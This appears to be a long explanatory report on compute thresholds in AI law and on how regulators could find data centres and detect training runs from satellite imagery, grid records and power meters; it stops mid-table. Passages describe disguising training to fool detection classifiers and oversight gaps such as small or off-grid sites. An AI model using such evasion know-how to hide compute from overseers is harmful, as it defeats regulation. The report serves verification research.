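*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty with a far lower limit. Countries would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, the number in two ordinary AI servers. The treaty would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Such a low capacity limit would leave little hardware unregistered wherever the operator puts it, but any such rule must still define when chips at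 separate sites form one cluster.

| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Does pausing matter? | Does location matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Total compute behind a model | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | No | No, if the model is on the EU market |
| SB 53 | Total compute behind a model | 10²⁶ operations | In force | No | Not for the count |
| RAISE Act | Total compute behind a model | Same models as SB 53 | In force from January 2027 | No | No, if the model is deployed in New York |
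| Executive Order 14110, model rule | Total compute behind a model | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked | No | Not for the count |
| Executive Order 14110, cluster rule | Peak speed of one data centre | 10²⁰ operations per second | Revoked | No | Yes |
| Treaty of Scher and colleagues | Capacity of a cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Proposed | No | Depends on what forms one cluster |

### Where the wording leaves doubt

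Flexible training raises some questions that the laws do not clearly settle. Most are about work that does not affect the final weights, or work done by more than one organisation.

#### Discarded work and old checkpoints

The European Commission gives two tests that conflict on whether to count steps that were lost in a failure and had to be repeated. The lost steps did not contribute to the finished model's capabilities, which suggests leaving them out. But they did update the parameters, and the Commission says developers should include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

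The Commission's examples do not resolve this either. Compute used to generate rejected synthetic data counts because the developer could not have selected the good samples without producing the bad ones. A lost hour of training served no such purpose, so it is more like the failed experiments that the guidelines exclude. Excluding the hour seems the more natural reading, but a cautious developer would count it.

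Repeated and discarded work is usually a small share of a run. In the training of Gemini 2.5, about 4.5% of steps were repeats or rollbacks. If a run discarded that share of its steps and kept 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of work, counting the discarded steps would bring its total to about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold. Whether such a run crosses the threshold can therefore depend on the method of calculation, without anyone noticing. Multiplying parameters by training tokens normally leaves repeated work out, while adding up chip-hours includes it unless the developer subtracts it.

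Estimates of training compute are uncertain by more than this anyway. The Commission accepts any method the developer believes to be accurate within 30%, so an honest estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could describe a run that used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed for measuring training compute, and SB 53 does not prescribe one. The amended RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York may be better placed to settle such details.

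Restarting from a much older checkpoint raises the same question on a larger scale. If the developer in the worked example found a fault and went back 30 days, it would discard about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU threshold. That run is far above the EU threshold with or without the discarded compute, but counting that much compute could push a smaller run over California's threshold.

The rules are clearer when a developer starts a new model from an old checkpoint. The EU guidelines include the compute used to produce the new model's starting weights, and SB 53 includes the original run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a shared base, then trains two different models from it with another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. Each model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds California's threshold. The chips performed only 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the two legal totals add up to 2.2 × 10²⁶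 because the shared base counts towards both models.

#### Several companies

EU law counts training compute per model, so the compute that several companies use to train one model is added together. Under the guidelines, if one company trains a model on behalf of another, the company that puts it on the market under its own name is responsible as the provider. If a consortium develops the model, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

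Covenant-72B, which at least 70 participants trained over the internet, shows how this might work. It used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the level for systemic risk but above the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as a sign that a language model is general-purpose. If its organisers offered it commercially in the EU, they would probably be responsible for its documentation, and the people who lent the chips would not. (An open-source release would be exempt from some of the paperwork.)

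California's wording is less clear, and it is uncertain how far a court would combine the contributions of separate companies. The definition of a frontier model counts the model's compute, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to how much compute "the person has used, or intends to use". The law also covers anyone who "initiated the training", which may include the organiser of a joint project. The $500 million revenue test combines companies under common ownership, but the compute definition does not mention them.

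#### Later fine-tuning

A developer may resume training months after the main run, perhaps at another site. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards the compute threshold in Executive Order 14110. They proposed counting it when it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. SB 53 explicitly counts all the compute a developer uses to fine-tune its own models.

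Heim and Koessler argued against counting fine-tuning at all. They gave three reasons. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. The known relationship between compute and performance covered only pre-training. Developers also fine-tune the same model so many times that measuring the compute each time would be impractical. The first reason has become weaker as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning. A rule that left out reinforcement learning would also miss some of the most flexible work.

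The EU rules count fine-tuning towards the threshold but are unclear about training after release. Recital 111 describes activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", but under the guidelines, developers should monitor their compute throughout the model's life. The guidelines treat everything the same developer does to a model after the main run starts as part of that model, even after release. On that reading, a developer cannot reset the count by pausing for a year and calling the result a new version.

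If another company does the later training, the Commission treats it as the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The indicative threshold for a significant change is a third of the original training compute, or about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a 10²⁶ FLOP model. If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original figure and the model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead.

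#### When notice falls due

An EU developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of it becoming known that it will. Under the guidelines, developers are expected to estimate the total before the main run begins, because they have to plan for the chips in advance. Notice for the 10²⁶ FLOP run would therefore be due within two weeks of that estimate. With the daily stops, the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 12 days instead of 10, but the deadline would be the same.

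A threshold is harder to apply to a run without a planned compute total, such as one that uses chips whenever they are free. Its developer has to keep a running count and give notice once it can reasonably foresee that the total will pass the threshold. If the run is slow or irregular, the developer may not be able to foresee this until later, and outsiders would find it difficult to prove when the developer knew.

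SB 53 does not require notice that a run has begun. Its main report is due when the developer releases the model. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law's phrase "intends to use" suggests that a company can become a frontier developer before its run reaches 10²⁶ operations, but the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. It is therefore unclear which duties, if any, apply to a model whose training has stopped halfway.

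The date of a run matters more for tests of company size than for compute thresholds. SB 53's revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York has also adopted a revenue test for large developers. A fast-growing company whose run was delayed from December to January could face additional duties, even though the run's compute would be the same.

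### How long can a run usefully be stretched?

Stretching a run doesn't change its total compute, so a threshold for total compute gives a developer no reason to do it. A developer could have a reason to stretch a run if the threshold is for cluster capacity, because a smaller cluster can reach the same total by running for longer.

The limit on a run's useful length comes from a formula by Epoch AI. Imagine a developer who wants the best possible model on a fixed date, D, and has to decide when to start. An earlier start gives more training time, but commits the developer to older chips, older algorithms and a smaller budget. Let T be the length of the run and g the combined growth rate of the three:

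g = growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of investment

What the run achieves by date D, in terms of compute adjusted for better algorithms, is then proportional to:

T × e^(g(D − T))

The first factor rises with a longer run and the second falls. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives 1 − gT = 0, so:

T = 1/g

These are continuous growth rates, the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples. If hardware improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, software improved by a factor of 3 and investment grew by a factor of 3.5, the rates would be 0.34, 1.10 and 1.25. They add up to 2.69, so T is 0.37 years, or about 4.5 months. Inputs for 2026 gave the same result. Epoch AI earlier calculated a limit of about nine months, which corresponds to rates that add up to 1.33.

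Runs become gradually less effective as they extend past the bound. At the faster rates, a nine-month run would achieve about 26% less than a 4.5-month run that finished on the same day with the same share of the budget, and an 18-month run would achieve about 80% less. In the worked example, the continuous run and the one with daily stops both fit within 4.5 months, while the version with half as many chips takes more than six months. But the daily stops delay the model by 19 days, in which time the adjusted compute available to a competitor would grow by about 15%.

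The formula assumes that the developer fixes everything at the start. A flexible run can add chips or move to newer ones partway through, so only the algorithms need to stay the same. If the developer could keep upgrading its hardware and raising its spending at the rates above, with no switching costs, the best run length would rise only from 4.5 months to nearly seven.

That is not nearly enough to get around a capacity limit as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. At present rates of progress, the result would be obsolete long before the run finished. But the proposed treaty is meant to slow progress, which would make long runs more attractive. A five-year run would be the best choice only if the three growth rates added up to about 0.2, less than a tenth of their 2026 total.

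## Can outsiders still find and size a site whose power use varies?

Outsiders can usually still find a large site whose power use varies, because its buildings, cooling equipment and electrical connections stay in place when the chips are idle. The same equipment lets them estimate how much computing the site could do. Estimating how much it has actually done is harder, especially if the chips sometimes pause.

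### How researchers find a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute's researchers find the sites in its data-centre database. The first clue is usually a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an entry in another database. The clue may give only a county, so the researchers search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for newly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

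From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. The equipment around it is more distinctive: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, cautions that analysts may still miss a very large data centre if they don't already know roughly where to look.

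Local permits provide some of the missing information. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so the operator normally needs an air-quality permit, which shows the number of generators and sometimes the owner's name and a blueprint. The generators' combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power, but Epoch AI warns that it is sometimes much lower, especially at the largest AI sites.

Requests for grid connections can also help outsiders find sites, though many of the proposed projects may never be built. In June 2026, Utility Dive reported that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking more than 438 gigawatts of requests from large customers, nearly 90% of it from data centres.

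Chip sales show how much hardware exists but not where it is. Epoch AI compares its database of sites with its estimate of chips sold, and calculates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because the database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and covers the United States best.

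### From fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove it. Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. They have worked out from the specifications of hundreds of products how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

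Site power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that goes to servers and network equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the site gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, and the industry's standard conversions are three gallons a minute per ton of cooling and 4,396 watts per ton:

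144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

Epoch AI could check the model against a known cooling capacity at only two sites, and the model's estimates were nearly exact at both. Where the researchers had another figure to compare, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers used the same reference data to tune it. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

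Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They therefore look for several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

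The FAS study reports a wider range for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, where Epoch AI's method gives roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. FAS got a better estimate from the substations. The local utility had said that one would supply 150 megawatts, and a third substation in the images was about the same size, so FAS inferred that it would supply another 150. The utility's later announcement matched that inference.

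Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at a site by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and network. For many servers, it multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74, so a 1,000-watt chip needs 1,740 watts, and 100 megawatts of IT power would support about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

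These errors may not change whether a site appears able to exceed a compute threshold. The 42-megawatt site in the earlier worked example completed 10²⁶ FLOP in 96 days, so it could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ in a year. If outsiders misjudged its size by a factor of 1.4, their estimate would fall between 2.7 and 5.3 × 10²⁶, all of which is above California's threshold. They could be confident that the site was capable of a run above the threshold, but they would not know whether it had carried one out.

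### Capacity and use

FAS concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than for tracking operations. Its case study of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, shows how well they track construction. The developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the foundations were unfinished, and the steelwork was still only nearing completion in August.

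Satellite images reveal much less once a site is operating. Cars in the car park indicate only that staff are present, and an image does not show how fast the cooling fans are turning. Heim and Pilz argued in 2024 that outsiders would struggle to learn the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images. FAS agrees that the chips are out of sight but defends using the images for broad estimates of capacity. Someone who worked on Epoch AI's database wrote the FAS study, so its support for Epoch AI's method is not fully independent.

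Pausing a run affects evidence of use but not evidence of capacity.

| Evidence | What it measures | What a frequently idle site looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images of buildings and equipment | Capacity | The same as a busy one |
| Permits | Planned capacity | The same |
| Grid connection request | Maximum demand | The same |
| Chip sales | Number of chips | The same |
| Thermal image | Heat at one moment | Busy or idle, depending on the moment |
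| Annual energy use | Total use | Like a smaller or less busy site |
| Hourly meter readings | Use in each hour | A site with visible gaps |

#### Heat

Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine whether a site has started operating. Satellites may soon be able to do the same. SatVu, a British company, launched the HotSat-2 satellite in March 2026, and the satellite's thermal images show details as small as 3.5 metres. FAS expects that such images could reveal heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but it leaves the question to future research, so its expectation is not evidence that a satellite can measure a site's workload this way.

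Each thermal image also shows only one moment. A site that stopped for four hours every day would look idle in about one in six images taken at random times, so a single image could be misleading. A series taken at different hours would show that the site was working most of the time.

#### Energy

The same daily stop would cut the site's annual energy use by a sixth if the operator switched the chips off, or by 10% if they idled at 40% power. A yearly total would not show why energy use was lower, because a site that ran three-quarters of its chips all year could report the same figure as one that ran all of them for nine months and then switched them off.

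But the site's total energy use does limit how much computing it could have done. The worked example needed 97 gigawatt-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP, so a site with the same chips that used only 50 could not have completed the run alone. A power cap reduced the figure to 81 gigawatt-hours, so the limit has to allow for more efficient operation. It would often rule out very little at a large site. A 100-megawatt site running all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours, enough for nine such runs, and the total does not show how much of that energy went to training.

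#### Extra chips and second sites

A developer that expects regular pauses may build a larger site to make up for them. To finish the example run in 96 days despite stopping for four hours a day, it would need 36,000 chips instead of 30,000. The site would then draw about 50 megawatts at full power instead of 42, and have more cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

If a training run moved to an identical site halfway through, outsiders would find two sites that could each have done it, and they could not tell from capacity estimates which one had.

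### Does joining a flexibility scheme make a site more visible?

A company that agrees to cut a site's power use on request might have to reveal more about the site than one that does not. A grid operator that relies on these cuts needs to know where the site is and how much power it normally uses. The operator also needs meter readings to confirm each cut and a way to send instructions or disconnect the site.

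The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in 2025, supports only part of this argument. It covers new or expanded grid connections that bring a site's total load above 75 megawatts, though the state's utility commission may set a lower threshold. The customer must show that it controls the land and tell its utility about similar requests elsewhere in Texas that might lead it to change its plans. It must also describe any backup generation that could supply at least half of its demand, and the utility passes those details to ERCOT.

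Most of these duties apply because the site is large, whether or not its owner wants to be flexible. The remote-control requirement applies for the same reason. If the grid is short of supply, utilities must have a way to cut power to most customers that connect to the high-voltage grid after 2025. In July 2026, Texas regulators went further for one data centre that shared a site with a power plant. Utility Dive reports that the data centre must be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes in an emergency, by physically disconnecting if necessary.

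The act also creates a voluntary scheme under which ERCOT pays customers of at least 75 megawatts to reduce demand with at least 24 hours' notice. It does not specify how to measure the reductions, but ERCOT would almost certainly need meter data and a baseline, an estimate of what the site would otherwise have used. Joining the scheme would therefore tell ERCOT more about a site, although it should already know the site's location and approximate size.

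Even then, a fall in grid demand would not prove that the chips had stopped, because in an emergency the act lets ERCOT tell large customers either to cut their load or to start their backup generators.

ERCOT can see the information that utilities collect under the standards, but customer-specific details are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. The act gives no AI regulator access to them, so a regulator would need separate legal authority to ask which Texas sites are large enough for a frontier training run.

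### Federal and European records

US federal rules are still changing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's June 2026 orders concern customers above 50 megawatts that connect at more than 69 kilovolts (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). Utilities outside the six regional grids may face similar action later, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*.

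Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, reported in July that PJM, one of the six grid operators, had proposed a register of large users whose power it could cut during shortages. In October, the commission rejected most of PJM's wider plan, finding that the proposed curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. But the commission has approved a register of users of 50 megawatts or more, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. PJM can therefore learn about large sites without first making their power use flexible.

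Grid reliability bodies want more technical detail about data centres because they have sometimes disconnected without warning. NERC (2026), which sets North American reliability standards, has analysed many such events since 2022. According to Electricity Forum's *NERC Level 3 Alert Raises Urgency on Data Centers*, NERC told grid planners in May 2026 to collect each computing site's minimum and maximum consumption and the split between IT and other equipment. Those figures would show how widely a site's power varies, but not when or why.

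The alert binds grid companies registered with NERC, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Data centres might later have to register too, under draft criteria described in Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*.

#### Energy surveys

A proposed federal survey would cover far more sites. On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed that data centres of 1 megawatt or more report every year, starting in 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of respondents at 1,400.

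That threshold is low enough to be useful for compute oversight. With the chips in the worked example, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 9.7 gigawatt-hours, or an average of about 1.1 megawatts over a year. The survey would therefore include nearly any single site that could reach the EU's threshold within a year, although newer chips would need less power.

It may still change or fail. The EIA's pilot surveys this year were voluntary and asked 196 companies about at least one data centre each. In 2024, the agency halted a survey of cryptocurrency miners after two companies sued, as Kearney reports for Reuters.

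A bill in Congress would go further by making the EIA publish information about existing and proposed data centres. Operators would have to disclose who owns each site and how much energy it uses, with fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to report, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). An AI regulator could then read the published figures.

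Under rules from 2024, the EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report each year to a European database. Each report has 24 items, according to *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*, an article on the technology site devtake. The European Commission runs the database, but it keeps each site's figures confidential and publishes only combined ones. Through its AI Office, the Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It is unclear whether the AI Office may use a site's energy report to check a developer's compute figures.

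| Record | Sites covered | Who receives site-level data | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas S.B. 6 | New or expanded connections above 75 MW | Utility, state utility commission, ERCOT | In force |
| PJM register | 50 MW or more | PJM | Approved |
| NERC alert | Large computing sites | Grid planners and operators | In force |
| EIA survey | 1 MW or more | EIA | Proposed |
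| Congressional bill | Existing and proposed data centres | EIA, then the public | Proposed |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kW of IT power or more | National authorities and the Commission | In force |

### What these records miss

A site that generates all its own electricity may not appear in grid records. The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026) reports that projects with no link to the grid generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, though they may still have to register with the state.

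Such a site needs its own power plants, which make it more conspicuous in other ways. At Colossus, xAI obtained permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Some sites use both the grid and a neighbouring power plant, so the grid meter may record only part of their consumption. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, the federal commission requires certain sites of this kind in PJM's region to have a meter separate from the generator's.

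Outsiders also cannot tell from the total for a shared campus how much any one customer used. Several companies may rent chips in one building, and Epoch AI notes that these arrangements are often secret. Even when one company owns a site, it can be unclear who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips and 237 megawatts of IT power, but marks Google DeepMind's use of it as speculative.

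Smaller sites are also easier to miss. Epoch AI says data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI compute, and the FAS study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. By the figures in the worked example, a 50-megawatt site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 81 days. Some sites that satellite researchers treat as low priorities could therefore train a model that California's law covers.

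Splitting a run across sites reduces its visibility more when each site is smaller. Each site in Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run would itself be a prominent data centre. Most of the machines that trained Covenant-72B over the internet could have gone unnoticed, because a participant needed only eight GPUs, which draw roughly 15 kilowatts. None of these surveys or registers would cover a site that small, but the run was also far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

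More frequent energy data would reveal pauses that annual totals hide. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley have asked for hourly figures in the EIA's compulsory survey, according to devtake. Hourly figures would show when a site stopped for four hours and how far its power use fell. But each figure would average about 3,600 of the one-second power swings that synchronous training produces, so the data could not show whether the chips had been training a model.

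## How can a power meter tell that a site is training a model?

During synchronous training, a site's power use rises and falls regularly, about once a second, in a pattern called the iteration cadence. A site that serves a model normally has no such pattern. Hourly energy figures average out the swings from training, but a meter that takes at least two readings a second can record them. In simulations, a detector that looked for the iteration cadence found at least 96% of the training runs that operators had not tried to hide, but its developers have not yet tested it at a real site.

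### Why training has a beat

A chip draws the most power when its circuits are calculating, so in synchronous training its power drops each time it waits for the other chips' results. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI racks, reports that the power of an NVIDIA H100 falls by 80% almost instantly when the chip stops to communicate. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses an average drop of 30% in its model of a whole site. The drop is smaller when chips keep calculating while they exchange data.

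The drops are visible from outside because the chips make them together. Suppose that 100,000 chips draw 700 watts each while calculating and 30% less while waiting. If they all wait at once, the site's power falls by:

100,000 × 210 W = 21 MW

If the chips ran independently, most of the rises and falls in their power draw would cancel out. The total variation would grow only with the square root of the number of chips, so it would be about 316 times smaller than if they ran in step, or roughly 0.07 megawatts.

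*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes these swings at a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with about 83,000 GB200 chips. When one pre-training job uses most of the chips, their power swings add up across the site because their peaks are only milliseconds apart in a cycle that lasts about a second. Instruments outside the site can also detect the swings. Ko and Zhu cite grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 hertz (Hz), or one cycle per second.

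Serving a model also involves short, repeated steps, one for each new token, but the mix of requests changes at every step, and separate copies of the model aren't synchronized. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues measured the power used by both training and serving on H100s at a US national laboratory, taking ten readings a second (*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, 2026). When they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on up to 64 chips, power rose and fell with the training steps. The variation grew in proportion to the number of machines, though this measure of variation also includes slower changes, such as start-up. When they served a model of the same size, power depended mainly on how fast requests arrived. It still sometimes dropped suddenly, so a detector has to look for regular changes in power, not just large ones.

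### What a single chip reveals

A chip working alone doesn't wait for other chips, so its power draw has almost no regular rise and fall. Two 2026 studies, using very different sensors, found that measurements of a single chip can still reveal training.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 covered 17 language models, each running normally and under three kinds of training, and the other 250 covered 25 states without AI work, including an idle chip. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It first separates AI work from other states, then training from normal running. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training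 data.

The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's weights. Power dips because the update mostly moves data through memory and involves little calculation. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, so a check on a model with longer steps might need a longer recording.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised by four methods. They tested each method on a classifier that had learned from the other three. The classifier recognised at least 99% of the training under three of the methods and 48–88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised the figure for the fourth method to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, so the same run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

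These are strong results for one chip in a laboratory. The classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, though that is still about 39,000 a second. But the probe has to sit next to the chip, so a verifier covering a large site this way would need many probes, permission to install them and probably a continuous presence on site.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used sensors built into NVIDIA chips to record nine measurements every second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Their 1,404 test runs covered nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Using 30 seconds of readings at a time, a random forest distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It was at least 99% accurate on undisguised work from a GPU model that it had not learned from.

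The study also included a five-round contest between the classifier and people trying to fool it. Across 20 types of disguise, the classifier recognised an average of about 92% of disguised training before it had learned from examples of that type. Its accuracy fell to 43–87% in the hardest cases, where the evaders had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Training on several chips at once was much harder to disguise, and the classifier recognised at least 99.6% of it.

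Rahman and Tajdari argue that anyone trying to hide training faces a physical limit. Training a model on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running it on the same text, because training also involves calculating the weight changes, which takes twice as much computation as making the predictions. But a verifier can't make that comparison directly without knowing how much text the chips have processed.

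Even with 98.2% accuracy, the classifier would also raise many false alarms at a site that operates all day. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second windows in which no training was happening. At that rate, a single chip doing only permitted work would produce about 88 false alarms across the 2,880 windows in a day. A verifier would have to combine results from many windows before accusing anyone.

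The more basic difficulty is trusting the readings, because they come from the operator's own chips and software. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the operator cannot alter or replace the readings, which would require tamper-resistant hardware. A smaller study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, used readings from a single GPU, and its detector learned only from training runs of Llama models. The detector recognised training of Qwen, a different family of language models, and distinguished it from serving and from training an image classifier. But none of these experiments used more than eight chips or measured the combined power of a large site.

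### Simulating a whole site

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) proposes putting a verifier-owned meter on the power supply of a rack or a whole site. The meter cannot measure individual chips, but it doesn't depend on readings from the operator's hardware.

The researchers had no recordings from a real site, so they generated their own with Ko and Zhu's model, which was built to study grid stability. In this model, a training run completes 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second. The chips calculate at nearly full power for 55–80% of each step, then use about 30% less while they exchange results. The main job takes 90% of the site's AI power, while smaller training jobs and fine-tuning jobs each take 5%.

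Ko and Zhu based the timing and power figures on published measurements, but the 90% share is an educated guess. Researchers from Meta and Amazon's cloud business told Ko and Zhu the results matched their experience, but companies don't release the records needed for a numerical comparison.

Kimpson and colleagues added one important feature, a beat that wanders. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of per cent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. In their version, the length of each step is:

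Step length = 1 ÷ (f × g × (1 + ξ))

Here f is the run's normal number of steps per second. The value of ξ changes randomly at every step, typically by about 0.1 in either direction. The value of g starts at 1 and drifts slowly away from it and back. If f is 0.9, each step normally takes 1.11 seconds. If a fault reduces g to 0.8, each step takes 1.39 seconds until the fault clears.

For comparison, the researchers simulated the same site with a serving job in place of the main training run. They represented serving as a steady load with random fluctuations and short pulses when new prompts arrived. Ko and Zhu offer no model of serving, so the researchers chose the size of these fluctuations themselves and deliberately made them large. In the frequency range the detector uses, the serving job fluctuates more than the training run, which makes the test demanding, but its fluctuations are spread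 over many frequencies. Only measurements from real serving sites could show whether the test is realistic.

### Following a beat that wanders

A simple test for a regular beat is to measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency and look for a peak. This works if the beat is steady, but if its frequency wanders, its energy spreads over many frequencies and the peak can disappear. A test of this kind detected 98% of simulated runs with a steady beat, but only 59% when the beat typically wandered by 0.1 Hz and 23% when it wandered by 0.4 Hz. Slowdowns of tens of per cent would cause about that much wandering, so the simple test could easily miss an ordinary run.

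Kimpson and colleagues instead use a Viterbi tracker, a method other researchers developed for sonar and later used to search for gravitational waves. It works in three stages.

First, the program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart.

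Next, it calculates how far each frequency stands out from the others in the same frame:

Contrast = ln (strength at this frequency ÷ median strength in the frame)

Finally, it looks for a path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each, that stays on high contrasts without jumping around. Each move to a neighbouring frequency costs one point:

Score = (sum of contrasts − number of moves) ÷ number of frames

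Suppose that a beat is 7.4 times as strong as the median, which gives it a contrast of 2. It is at 0.875 Hz in one frame and at 0.9375 Hz in the next two. A path that follows the beat scores (2 + 2 + 2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 1.67, where the 1 subtracted is the penalty for changing frequency. A path that stays at 0.875 Hz scores only (2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67 if the contrast there falls to zero after the beat moves. Random fluctuations rarely give a path a high score for long, because the strongest frequency in one frame is often far from the strongest in the next.

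There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the program doesn't have to try them all. At each frame, it keeps only the best path to each of the 23 frequencies, since a worse path to the same point can never overtake a better one.

The program reports training if the best score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at about 0.91, so that only 1% of recordings from sites with no main training run would exceed it. In one example, a serving site scored 0.73.

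With this threshold, the tracker detected every run whose beat wandered by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% of runs at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A wander of 1.5 Hz is extreme for a beat that starts between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, so the tracker should miss very few ordinary runs if the simulation is realistic. The false-alarm rate is less certain because it is based on two false alarms in 200 recordings, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.3% to 3.6%.

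### What the meter has to do

The researchers repeated the test with slower meters and with meters that averaged each reading over a longer time.

| Meter | Undisguised training runs detected |
| --- | --- |
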